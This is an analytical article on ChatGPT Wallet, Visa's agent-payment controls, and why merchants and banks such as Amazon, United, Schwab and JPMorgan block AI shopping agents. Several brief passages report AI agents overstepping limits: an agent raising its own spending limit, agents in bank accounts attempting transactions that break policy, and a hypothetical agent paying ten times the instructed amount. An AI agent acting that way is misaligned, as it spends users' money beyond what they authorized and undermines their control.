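When a user delegates purchases to an agent, limits have to apply before the agent chooses, and some will have to cover more than one purchase. If a parent allows an agent to spend $80 a month on diapers, for example, someone has to add up the month's purchases. The fields that Visa requires include a maximum amount but no running total. Visa could track the total for a Visa card, but if the parent also has an American Express card in the wallet, neither network sees all the spending, and only OpenAI could enforce the limit across both.

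When a user changes their limits, Visa again requires the method, result and time of a security check. This should make it harder for an agent to raise its own limit without the user noticing, as long as the company running the agent reports the check honestly.

#### Merchant restrictions

Visa's system restricts each payment to one merchant, because the agent has to name the merchant when it asks for payment details. The agent therefore can't get the details for one shop and use them at another, but it can still choose a bad shop. To prevent that, the user needs a broader rule, such as a list of trusted shops or a permitted category.

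In June, Visa wrote that it "enforces" restrictions by merchant category. But Visa does not require a purchase instruction to include a merchant or a category, so a company could build an agent that sets no such restriction. OpenAI's wallet currently does not let users set merchant restrictions.

Checking that a payment goes to the right shop is hard because the agent and Visa's network identify shops differently. The agent uses the shop's name and web address. Visa's network uses an identifier that comes from the merchant's bank, where the shop may be registered under a different company name. Visa has to match the two to confirm that they refer to the same business. In its overview, Visa wrote that a mechanism for linking these identifiers "must be available," and it described the product as still in development. Visa may have solved this since then. If it hasn't, a merchant restriction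 could block legitimate purchases or allow some that it should block.

Limits by store category have a different weakness, because one store can sell many kinds of products. If a user wants the agent to buy headphones, a rule that allows only electronics stores would block the purchase at a department store, but would let the agent buy a television at an electronics store. OpenAI's planned limits by category of purchase would match what users want more closely. OpenAI can check the items more easily than Visa or the issuer can, because the wallet shows users what is in the cart.

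#### Approvals

Approval is the only control ChatGPT Wallet users have today. OpenAI's software prompts the user for it and, according to Constantin, the network then issues the payment token. The user checks the purchase and can reject it for reasons that no stored rule covers. For example, a user who sees children's headphones in the cart can refuse them even though they cost less than $150 and come from a respectable shop.

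Visa's system could let customers require approval for only some of an agent's purchases. In its June article, Visa listed "required approval thresholds" among the controls that a customer could set. This presumably means that an agent could buy cheap items by itself but would have to ask before buying expensive ones. OpenAI has not announced this option.

Under delegation, the security check would move to the start, when the user approves a set of limits. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI plans "enhanced safeguards including biometric checks" for this step. Visa's instruction format records when the user passed the check, so Visa could tell a recent approval from an old one. It is unclear whether the issuer would receive that information before deciding on the payment.

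## The case for agent payments made by Visa and OpenAI

Visa and OpenAI both expect agents to eventually buy things without asking the user each time. Visa's Jack Forestell has made most of the public case for this, in two essays and several appearances this year. OpenAI's executives have said less. In Visa's June press release, Marco Mahrus, who leads OpenAI's commerce partnerships, predicted that commerce would happen "in many more places and in many more ways" and that agents would help people with purchases, payments and "more complex transactions."

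Put together, the companies' argument has four premises:

1. People already use AI to choose what to buy.
2. Paying is the step that needs the most trust.
3. Card networks already have the fraud checks, the participating merchants and the dispute rules that can supply this trust.
4. Users can therefore start by approving every purchase and hand over more as the agent builds a record.

### What each group is supposed to gain

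In its June article, Visa said, without giving figures, that shoppers would save time on research and routine orders, merchants would reach new customers, issuers would keep control over risk as agents began to pay, and businesses would handle procurement and invoices more efficiently.

The best evidence concerns merchants and comes from neither Visa nor OpenAI. According to Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend*, shoppers who reached retailers' websites from AI search tools such as ChatGPT bought nine times as often as those who came from social media. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, so it has an interest in the result. These shoppers went to the retailer's own site, so the figure is better evidence for letting AI recommend products than for letting it pay.

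Forestell also suggests that agents could get shoppers better prices. At a conference in March, covered by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), he described himself as a "lazy" consumer who keeps adding things to his cart at the same shop because he is already there. An agent could split the order among the shops with the best offers. That sounds useful, but he didn't estimate the savings, and splitting orders would mean more of the separate deliveries that Walmart's customers worried about.

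Forestell also expects agents to reduce failed payments, which would help merchants and issuers. He offered no data for this either, and OpenAI is currently warning merchants about fraud systems that decline legitimate orders from agents.

Forestell thinks businesses will adopt agent payments before consumers do, because businesses deal with known suppliers under existing contracts and controls. He does have a business example in Ramp, which helps companies manage their spending and is giving its customers AI agents that pay invoices with virtual Visa cards and match the payments to the accounts. His prediction is plausible, though Visa and OpenAI have so far agreed only to explore business uses together.

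His largest claim was a forecast that efficiencies from agentic AI would bring GDP growth of 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. He did not say who made the forecast. It covers agentic AI in general, so it is weak evidence for letting agents pay.

### People already choose with AI

The companies' starting point is well supported. Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, wrote that 72% of US consumers have used an AI assistant to discover products. The figure comes from a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 people that Visa commissioned in May. Digital Transactions' *Visa Predicts Agentic Commerce Will Be Mainstream in 2026* reported earlier Visa research finding that 47% of US shoppers use AI for at least one shopping task. The gap may reflect growth, or just the difference between having tried AI for shopping and using it now.

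Visa's Rubail Birwadker went further, telling Axios in June that what people learn from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is influencing more than one in five transactions. Axios gave no source or method, and it isn't clear which transactions he meant. If he meant all of Visa's, which number about 300 billion a year and include subscription renewals and streaming bills, chatbots would be influencing more than 60 billion payments a year, which is hard to believe. A payment message doesn't show whether the customer consulted a chatbot first, so Visa would need a survey or someone else's data to know.

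Salesforce published a similar number, which may or may not be the source of Birwadker's. It credited AI and agents with 20% of retail sales in the 2025 holiday season, or $262 billion. That is about 20% of the $1.29 trillion Salesforce counted in online sales, so the figure seems to leave out most purchases in physical shops. It also covers much more than chatbots. In its report on the week of Black Friday, Salesforce counted orders influenced by personalized product recommendations and automated customer service, including the retailers' own, so a shopper who clicked on a recommended product could be counted without having used ChatGPT.

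Even if Birwadker is right, people who ask an AI for advice may not want it to buy for them. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, accepts that most don't yet. "We are seeing adoption for shopping, but not yet for autonomous payments," he told a conference in September, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*. He said people still go to sellers' websites to pay.

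The companies reply that purchases will come later. In a CNBC interview quoted by Inquisitr, OpenAI's Chaya Nayak called the wallet "the next step" after product research. She said that if people find something they are excited to buy, OpenAI wants to get them "through to that endpoint." Forestell compares this to online and mobile shopping, where the technology also arrived before people were in the habit of using it.

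Those two technologies succeeded, but the more recent Instant Checkout did not. Visa has also been too optimistic about timing. In December 2025, it forecast that agents would become mainstream in 2026 and that millions of people would use them for this year's holiday purchases. By September, McInerney was explaining why customers still made the payments themselves.

### Paying takes more trust

Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that moving from recommendations to purchases "just requires a whole different level of trust." This premise has the strongest support of the four. In the Harris Poll survey, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, a third of the share who had used it to find products. In a survey in Canada described in Visa's *The rise of agentic AI*, more than a third of respondents wanted human oversight of high-value purchases, and nearly 30%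 wanted a "panic button" to take back control from an agent.

Lack of trust may not be the only obstacle, since people might trust an agent completely and still prefer to pick their own couch. Forestell partly conceded this in an earlier interview with Fortune, when he said agents would not take over all shopping. He suggested they would suit errands that are boring, such as buying groceries, or complicated, such as booking travel.

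Research by Visa and the payments publication PYMNTS complicates Forestell's answer. In PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout*, Michele Herron, a senior vice president at Visa, said the research found a strong correlation between using AI and loving to shop. The people who use AI most when they shop may therefore be the ones who least want an agent to do it for them. They could still delegate dull purchases such as diapers and printer ink, so Forestell's answer may hold for those.

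### What the card networks can supply

Forestell (2026) argued in *Agentic Commerce* that nobody building a shopping agent would choose "something experimental" to pay with. Visa already connects 14,500 financial institutions with merchants worldwide, and it analyzes hundreds of signals across its transactions to assess risk. Birwadker made the same point from the cardholder's side in PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, saying that a Visa card works "exactly the same way" wherever its owner goes. Visa also argues that agents should fit into merchants' existing payment, fraud and settlement systems.

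This is an advantage because a new payment company would have to sign up banks and shops and write its own rules for disputes. OpenAI has already found that shops are slow to join a new program.

Visa also cites the Harris Poll survey, in which the share of people who would trust AI with a payment rose from 23% to 61% when Visa secured the transaction. McInerney said it exceeded 70% among people who use large language models at least weekly. But these are survey answers, and Visa paid for the survey. Harris put the payment question to about 1,030 people "per brand tested," which suggests that it asked about other brands too, but Forestell reported only Visa's result. If American Express or people's own banks would have reassured them just as much, the effect isn't specific to Visa. A familiar name can also make people feel safer without making the agent better at shopping.

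Existing systems are designed for human buyers, which makes it hard for agents to buy things. Forestell acknowledges that a legitimate agent can be blocked "because it looks similar to an attacker." Herron told PYMNTS that agents using websites designed for people can meet "about a 70% failure" at some point before completing a purchase. PYMNTS did not explain how anyone measured this, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate, but even half that rate would mean that agents often can't buy from shops that accept Visa cards. The research by Visa and PYMNTS also found that only about 15% of merchants have catalogs that software can read. Pogorelec concluded that merchants "will have to do most of the adjusting."

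Forestell said in March that agents' transactions "are going to be riskier" than earlier kinds of online payment. He likened this to the start of online shopping, which was also riskier than shopping in person, and said the industry responded then with new ways to authenticate customers. In June, Visa announced a registry of verified agents and merchants and a tool that scores how ready a merchant's site is for agents, Digital Commerce 360 reported. Forestell said more than 150 issuers are testing agent payments with Visa.

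So Visa has a strong foundation but is still building much of what agents need. The comparison with early online shopping is also limited, because the main problem then was confirming that the buyer was the cardholder. Identity checks don't help when the cardholder's own agent buys the wrong thing.

### From approving everything to not checking

Visa and OpenAI both expect users to eventually stop approving each purchase. Visa (2025) described four steps, in which AI first recommends products, then starts payments that the user confirms, then handles low-risk purchases by itself "within tight controls," and finally manages complex purchasing with little human input. In his September essay, Forestell wrote that consumers would need to experience reliable purchases with a human involved before they moved to full autonomy. He imagined an agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" after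 it had requested approval a thousand times.

OpenAI plans a similar kind of delegation, in which users set and approve limits in advance. In the statement Steele quoted, OpenAI also promised clear records of what the user allowed. Nayak has been more careful about the present, describing the goal as a foundation that is "safe and easy to use," as Constantin reported.

People do delegate to each other this way. A manager might check every order a new assistant places for the first few months and then stop. But the manager learns about the assistant mostly from the mistakes she catches, and a list of successful purchases leaves those out.

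Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 purchases. The user rejects 30 of them, because the headphones are for children or the flight leaves at 5 a.m., and is happy with the other 970. The record of completed purchases is perfect, but only because the user checked each proposal. If the user had delegated the decisions to the agent, 30 of the purchases would have been bad, or about one in 33.

The relevant measure is therefore how often people reject or change the agent's proposals. Records of refusals would be more useful than records of approvals for deciding when to stop checking, but neither company has announced plans to publish them. OpenAI could also have an agent record which orders it would have placed without asking, while the user still decides, and then compare those orders with the user's decisions for each kind of purchase.

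If the user never rejects anything, the evidence is much better. If every purchase has the same independent chance of being wrong and the user would notice any mistake, zero mistakes in 1,000 purchases would put the error rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But someone who makes three purchases a week through an agent would need more than six years to reach 1,000. After 50 purchases without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 6%.

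OpenAI could overcome the small numbers by pooling many users' records, and its limited launch may be a way to start. The assumptions are harder to fix. A user who taps the fingerprint sensor without reading will approve whatever is in the cart. That user would probably notice the wrong headphones when the box arrived, but might never notice paying $15 too much. A long run of grocery orders is also weak evidence of how well the agent books flights. And because OpenAI regularly replaces the AI models behind its products, the agent that offers to stop checking may differ somewhat from the one that made the earlier purchases.

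Other people may change their behavior too. A dishonest shop gains little from tricking an agent into a bad order if a person will read the order before approving it. The trick becomes more profitable once nobody reads the orders, and a record from the years when people approved them would not show this risk.

The companies' best answer is that delegation would come with limits. If a parent lets an agent spend up to $80 a month on diapers, the parent can lose at most $80 in a month, and can probably return some of the diapers. This is a reasonable choice as long as the agent's mistakes are rare and cheap.

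This answer is convincing for small, routine purchases, but it means that the protection comes mainly from the spending limits, which OpenAI has not launched yet, and much less from the thousand approvals in Forestell's story. Limits also protect users less as purchases get bigger. To let an agent buy a $1,200 couch, a user has to set a limit of at least $1,200, and the agent could spend that money on the wrong couch.

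## Why some merchants and banks block AI agents

A merchant that accepts Visa still decides who may use its website, and its fraud system can reject an order even when the card is valid.

An agent buying Forestell's headphones could fail at several points. When it opens the shop's site, anti-bot software may block the page or require proof that the visitor is human. If the agent reaches the payment form, it can enter a valid token, and the issuer may accept the payment. But the shop may still cancel the order if its fraud system gives it a bad score.

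A legitimate order can get a bad score because of where it comes from. Each dot works on its own cloud computer with its own browser, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's guide to the wallet. The shop therefore probably receives an unfamiliar card number over a connection from a data center instead of a customer's home, much as it might from a thief trying a list of stolen cards.

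Many blocks are accidental. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists obstacles for agents that use ordinary web pages, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be solvable only by humans) and limits on how fast a visitor can load pages. According to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, human checks have stopped agents even at Walmart, which is helping to write a standard for dealing with them.

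A few such obstacles in a row can stop most purchases. If three checks each stopped one order in three, only about 30% of orders would get through. So even if Visa's Michele Herron is right that agents fail about 70% of the time on websites designed for people, most shops may not want to keep them out, though some large companies do.

### Amazon and its lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon has gone furthest by suing Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the public dispute began in November 2025. Amazon claimed that the assistant's access to its servers violated computer hacking laws. In March 2026, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon, according to *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI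 Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, lifted the ban on Perplexity on August 4 because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

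Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. That decision settled only whether to bar the assistant during the lawsuit. The lawsuit was still under way after the August ruling, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

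In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the court was judging Amazon's chances under hacking laws at an early stage, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar." The court's reasoning may also fit Perplexity's Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, better than a dot, which runs on a cloud computer that OpenAI provides. A court might be less willing to treat a dot's visit as the user's own.

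More importantly, the ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon still blocks them with software. By early October, it had blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its shopping site, according to ClawBeat. Steele cites a GeekWire report that Amazon did so almost immediately. CNBC reported in November that Amazon also stops OpenAI's agents from buying there. A ChatGPT Wallet user therefore can't send a dot to the largest online store in the US, whichever card is in the wallet.

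Amazon also has a competing interest. PPC Land's *OpenAI launches Instant Checkout for ChatGPT with Stripe partnership* noted that Amazon was blocking the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta while developing its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and a "buy-for-me" feature.

### United Airlines

On November 11, 2026, United changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The contract now forbids passengers from using an AI agent to book, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from United.

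United's ban covers software that acts even partly by itself, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions," according to *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026). So it applies to a ChatGPT Wallet purchase even if the user has checked the flight and approved it with a fingerprint. Schlappig warns that the wording may also catch tools that search for flights bookable with miles. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the rule. A traveler whose agent manages to book a flight could therefore still lose the seat.

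United's press release, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), gives two main reasons:

- **Account security.** Customers who share their login details with an AI assistant may expose sensitive information. The assistant may also buy things, change the account or spend miles when the customer didn't intend it.
- **Federal rules.** An agent could violate aviation regulations. At check-in, for example, a person has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

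Both concerns are reasonable, but they justify only a narrower rule. An agent could book the flight and leave check-in to the passenger. ChatGPT Wallet hides the card number from the agent, and United could have banned password sharing without banning purchases.

United's commercial motive better explains why the ban is so broad. According to Cross, chief executive Scott Kirby has said United wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. The restrictions also cover agents that book through travel agencies and sites that collect fares from many airlines. United says it is targeting "unauthorized" agents, so it could admit some later on its own terms.

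### Schwab, JPMorgan and access to accounts

Banks are mainly worried about agents that log in to customers' accounts, which an agent doesn't need to do to pay by card.

By mid-October 2026, the brokerage Charles Schwab and the bank JPMorgan Chase were both blocking outside agents. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Schwab blocks agents that try to log in on a client's behalf. According to *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Gizmodo article, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that when a client gives a chatbot a password, neither the client nor Schwab can fully control what the outside system does. The same summary reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside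 agents into its systems because of the potential threat to customers. JPMorgan's restriction currently applies to agents that retail customers use.

Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi as other banks with similar policies. According to Smalley's *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (2026), Bank of America warned customers in early November never to share their user IDs and passwords with agents.

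The banks have a strong case because a password gives an agent much more power than a payment token does. If Visa's checks work as the company describes, the token for the headphones can pay only $144 to one shop. A bank password may let whoever holds it read years of statements, transfer the customer's savings and change the phone number the bank would call about a suspicious transfer. When someone enters the right password, the bank can't easily tell whether it was the customer, the customer's agent or a thief.

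Banks have already detected AI agents inside customers' accounts, and some agents have tried to make transactions that would break bank policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*.

Agents could also make fraud claims harder to judge. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $200 bill and the agent sends $2,000. The customer gave the agent the password and told it to make a payment, but never agreed to this one. To decide whether it owes a refund, the bank would need to know what the customer told the agent, but it can't see that conversation. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) reports that banks' fears include financial losses and transactions that customers didn't want.

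Wurster said Schwab was blocking dozens of attempts a week, not yet hundreds. He took this as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their finances. The number may also be low because Schwab catches only some of the agents, or because clients who know about the block don't try.

Schwab is preparing to let outside AI models connect through its own systems, where they will be able to see account balances and help with research but not move money. A shared password can't limit a model's access this way.

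JPMorgan keeps agents out of customers' accounts but lets them spend on its credit cards through ChatGPT Wallet. The wallet accepts credit cards from Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, once the cardholder confirms the link in the Chase app, according to PyTorchKR. This lets JPMorgan check the customer when the card is added, and it can decline any later payment. The wallet doesn't accept debit cards, which take money directly from a bank account.

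So the banks' blocks are weak evidence that issuers oppose agent payments. The blocks may still limit what agents can do for people, since an agent that can't see a checking account can't warn its user that a $1,200 couch would leave too little for the rent.

### What merchants could lose

Retailers can lose from an agent's purchase even when the agent makes no mistakes. In *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, a commentary on The Verge's reporting, Neely (2026) writes that a company that spent 20 years building a direct relationship with its customers doesn't want an intermediary to answer their questions, keep the data and take part of the profit.

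A shop gets more from a person's visit than the sale of one item. The customer might see products that brands have paid to promote, add a carrying case to the order and sign up for a newsletter. An agent told to find headphones for less than $150 will probably buy only the headphones. Suppose the shop normally earns $25 on the headphones and an average of $10 per order from advertising and extra items. If the agent's order brings in only the $25, it is worth almost 30% less to the shop.

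The shop also loses control over how customers see its prices. On its own pages, it can show a discount next to the old price, offer a bundle or promise free delivery on a larger order. An agent may reduce all this to one line in a comparison with other shops. Forestell's idea of splitting an order among the shops with the best offers would save him money but reduce the shops' profit margins.

Abuse is another reason for blocking agents. Shops adopted anti-bot software because people use bots to copy catalogs, test stolen cards and buy up scarce products for resale. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare has listed 14 problems with AI agents and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in the subject, but its main point is sound. A website can identify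 the visiting agent but can't tell who sent it.

This matters because many customers share the same agent. If one customer uses a dot to place fraudulent orders, a shop that can't tell the users apart has to block every dot or none. Rijo describes a partial solution called a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition is taking the wider problem of agent identity to the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet.

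Agents could also cause more returns and disputes. If an agent misreads a product page and orders children's headphones, the shop has to deal with the return. Employees may also have trouble finding the purchase by card number. According to PyTorchKR, OpenAI warns that the last four digits on the receipt may differ from those on the customer's card. A rise in returns is a reasonable prediction but has not yet been established.

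Technology can address some of these objections. Better identification should reduce the risk from bad bots, and agents may make fewer mistakes as AI models improve. But retailers have more reason to block an agent that is better at comparing shops and ignoring advertising.

Some businesses that block agents might allow them if paid. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program, according to Neely. He suggests blocking could be a negotiating position, though he thinks the web could also split into sites that accept agents and sites that don't.

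### What OpenAI and Visa offer merchants

OpenAI responds that customers still buy directly from the merchant. According to Newsroom America, the company says businesses keep their customer relationships and control over pricing, fulfillment, returns and customer service. This addresses some of what retailers disliked about Instant Checkout, as does the lack of a fee for now.

It doesn't fully answer the objection about the customer relationship. The shop gets the customer's order and delivery address, but the agent has done the browsing. The customer may never see the shop's pages, and the shop doesn't learn which other products the customer considered.

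For accidental blocks, OpenAI has a more practical answer. Its Commerce Partner Playbook asks merchants to do several things:

- **Let the agent in.** Merchants should set their firewalls to recognize the signed requests that identify OpenAI's agents.
- **Recognize the customer.** Their fraud systems should read information about the user from the "Forwarded" header, a part of the agent's web request. This should let them consider the person behind the order as well as the cloud computer that sent it.
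- **Describe the products.** Constantin reports that the playbook also covers uploading product feeds, which are lists that software can read, and setting up business profiles in ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI, merchants can accept the wallet only if they let agents in and recognize genuine orders from them. This may take some work, even though merchants don't need to build a special connection to the wallet.

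OpenAI is also working with companies that already screen merchants' orders for fraud (Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd) and process their payments (Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe). This is probably the most promising part of the plan because if Signifyd, for example, learns to recognize a dot's legitimate orders, many of its clients could benefit without changing much themselves. It is unclear how far this work has progressed.

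PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), based on an interview with Visa's Pavan HS, notes that Visa's tokens can connect an agent's purchase with later returns and refunds. That could help with the mismatched card digits. But according to the article, identifying legitimate agents without weakening fraud controls is still an unsolved problem.

A shop that rejects every unusual order will turn away honest customers who use agents, but relaxing its rules for agents gives thieves a reason to shop through them too. A valid signature shows that OpenAI's agent sent the request, but a thief who has added a stolen card to the wallet would send requests with the same valid signature. The shop then depends on the issuer's check when the card was added and on OpenAI's controls.

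### Merchants that welcome agents

Other merchants see agents as a source of customers. In *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else*, Ginzburg (2026) argues that agents stop sending customers to websites that block them, without complaint. Ginzburg runs an AI company, so he isn't neutral, but Meta gave a similar answer when websites blocked Muse.

The argument is strongest for shops that few people know. An agent might find a good pair of headphones at a small shop its user has never heard of, and the shop would gain a sale even if the user never looked at its other products. Amazon has less to gain, because millions of people already go there without ChatGPT.

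If only United blocked AI agents, they could book its competitors' flights instead. According to Neely, The Verge reported that Delta was also stopping agents from booking tickets, so United stands to lose fewer sales from its ban.

Some evidence suggests that most large retailers were open to agents before the recent wave of blocks. PPC Land cites September 2025 research in which most major UK and US retailers actively welcomed AI agents, with Amazon as the exception. But that was more than a year before ChatGPT Wallet, and a retailer that welcomes an agent bringing shoppers to its website may feel differently about one that does the shopping itself.

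Walmart seems to want agents, but on terms it helps set. After disappointing results with Instant Checkout, it joined Meta, Stripe and others in developing an open standard for how agents communicate with businesses, according to ClawBeat. Such a standard could let a retailer show agents its stock, offers and loyalty prices directly, which might recover some of what it loses when shoppers don't look at its pages.

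Some shops may accept agents without really having chosen to. Neely mentions that Google has automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout. Default enrollment could open many more shops to agents, but it is weak evidence of how many merchants want them.

### How many shops an agent can use

The 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa are a very loose upper limit on where an agent can shop. Only a tiny fraction of Visa's merchants are known to refuse agents. They include Amazon, United, Delta and Yelp, and may include Cars.com and Amtrak, where users have reported new blocks. But counting merchants understates the problem, because Amazon and the big airlines account for so much online spending.

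Herron's 70% failure rate covers agents in general. A better measure for ChatGPT Wallet would be the share of attempted purchases that end in a completed order, with the failures broken down by reason. The count would have to start when the agent opens a shop's website, because many attempts will end before the user has anything to approve. OpenAI should be able to collect most of this data from its own agents.

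Accidental blocks will probably become less common as fraud companies and merchants adjust, but companies may keep deliberate blocks for as long as they can afford to lose the sales. A user who wants headphones can usually find another shop, while one who needs a nonstop flight that only United operates will have to book it without an agent.

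## Press reaction and whether people let agents buy

Even a shop that welcomes agents will sell little to them unless people are willing to let software pay.

### Headlines and first comments

In June, Fortune ran the Associated Press story by Ortutay and Sweet under a headline saying Visa thought it was a great idea for agents to "shop and pay for things without human approval." The headline presented what Visa hopes to reach eventually as the starting point, though the end of the story reports that Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first.

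Analysts were more interested in whether the plan would work. EMARKETER said that ChatGPT "has struggled to find the right formula for AI commerce," but thought Visa's reach would help.

The tone of coverage when the wallet launched in November depended heavily on the outlet. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, had a neutral line under its joking headline about agents making purchases. The headline is imprecise, because users add a credit card and the wallet doesn't need a bank login. Constantin's headline used OpenAI's own phrase, "safe and easy to use." Steele was more doubtful and named customers as a hurdle, because they keep reading about AI that makes things up and about security breaches that OpenAI has admitted its models committed.

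Readers' comments were harsher, at least on Slashdot, a long-running forum for people who work with computers. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) carried the joke label "what-could-possibly-go-wrong dept.", and the first two commenters agreed with the joke. One, who teaches IT security, looked forward to new teaching material "when (not if) this goes spectacularly wrong," and added that products must be safe without relying on users to be careful. This objection is serious because the wallet's only control for users is their own attention at the approval screen.

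OpenAI drew a similar response in May, when it began letting Pro subscribers in the US link their bank accounts to ChatGPT and ask questions about their spending. Tom's Guide's *'What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI'* described the immediate reaction online as largely negative. A commenter in a Slashdot (2026) thread about the feature mocked the idea of giving bank details to "a hallucinating chatbot."

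Two early comments on one forum and a journalist's selection of angry posts about a different product show some of the objections people raise, but they can't show how common those objections are. People who are content with a new feature have little reason to write about it.

### Consumer organizations

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for buyers, has written about AI agents several times, though not about the Visa deal. In its Consumer Finance AI Standard, it sets out what it thinks people are owed when AI products handle their money, and it objects to manipulation and to products that serve "the company instead of the customer."

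Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* asks whether agents will serve people's interests or become "sophisticated sales funnels." Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* reports that in a survey by the marketing company Quad, 75% of respondents said they would trust agents less if brands' money influenced the recommendations.

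Consumer Reports is trying to shape shopping agents, so its criticism is milder than that of someone who wants to stop them. Staff from OpenAI and Visa attended the workshop behind that post, and *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes prototypes that Consumer Reports built with Visa and Skyfire, a payments startup.

For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. For each of five possible uses of AI agents, between 56% and 74% of respondents were at least somewhat uncomfortable with the use. 57% did not believe that current laws adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services.

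People may come to like AI in general without trusting it with their money. Among chatbot users, 47% felt very comfortable with AI that gives driving directions, compared with 25% of other people. For an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums from driving data, the figures were 6% and 4%. The comparison is imperfect, because that algorithm works for the insurer, while a shopping agent is supposed to work for the customer.

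### The case against letting an agent buy

Someone could trust ChatGPT Wallet completely and still have little reason to use it.

Many people like choosing what they buy. Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, a paper from the polling company Ipsos, describes buying an electric bike. Google's Gemini compared specifications and prices and narrowed the options to two models within minutes. Wilson then read Reddit, texted friends who cycle, and went to a shop to try both bikes. Gemini had done the tedious part, but an agent that also placed the order would have taken over the part Wilson wanted to do in person.

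Checking an agent's work also takes time. In late 2025, the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 846 US consumers. Of the respondents who had turned to AI for help with something they bought recently, 54% felt they had to verify everything it told them, and 62% said information from AI tools had wasted their time. Practical Ecommerce reported that 56.4% of US respondents to a survey by Omnisend, a marketing software company, always or usually double-checked AI recommendations before buying. AI models have improved since Gartner's survey, so its percentages may be lower now, but users who can't tell which recommendations are wrong still have to check all of them.

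Most of the time that AI saves a shopper comes from research, which doesn't require letting the agent pay. The wallet adds the ability to check out. Suppose filling in the shop's forms takes three minutes, while reading the agent's cart carefully and approving it takes one. The agent saves two minutes. If it orders the wrong headphones and the user misses the mistake, returning them and chasing the refund might take 40 minutes. At those invented but reasonable figures, the agent wastes more time than it saves if more than one order in 20 has a mistake like this that the user wouldn't have made alone. For customers who already use Apple Pay or Shop Pay, the forms take seconds, so the agent saves almost no time at checkout.

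Delegation would also save the minute spent on approval, but nobody would catch a mistake before the shop ships the order. Some purchases can't be returned, and a nonrefundable flight on the wrong day could cost more than an agent saves its user in a year.

Skeptics could add that the purchases people would most readily hand over, such as diapers, take very little time and are already available by subscription. Purchases that take hours, such as a couch, are the ones where a wrong choice is expensive and people care most about choosing. An agent would then be useful only if people make enough purchases that are tedious and time-consuming but inexpensive to get wrong.

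Some purchases do suit an agent. A week's groceries can mean 40 small decisions, and a mistaken brand of rice costs only a few dollars. Waiting for a price to drop also suits an agent, because few people want to check a web page every morning for a month. Ipsos's respondents seemed to agree, as they were much more open to having AI watch a price and buy when it fell than to having AI buy things automatically in general.

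### What surveys have found

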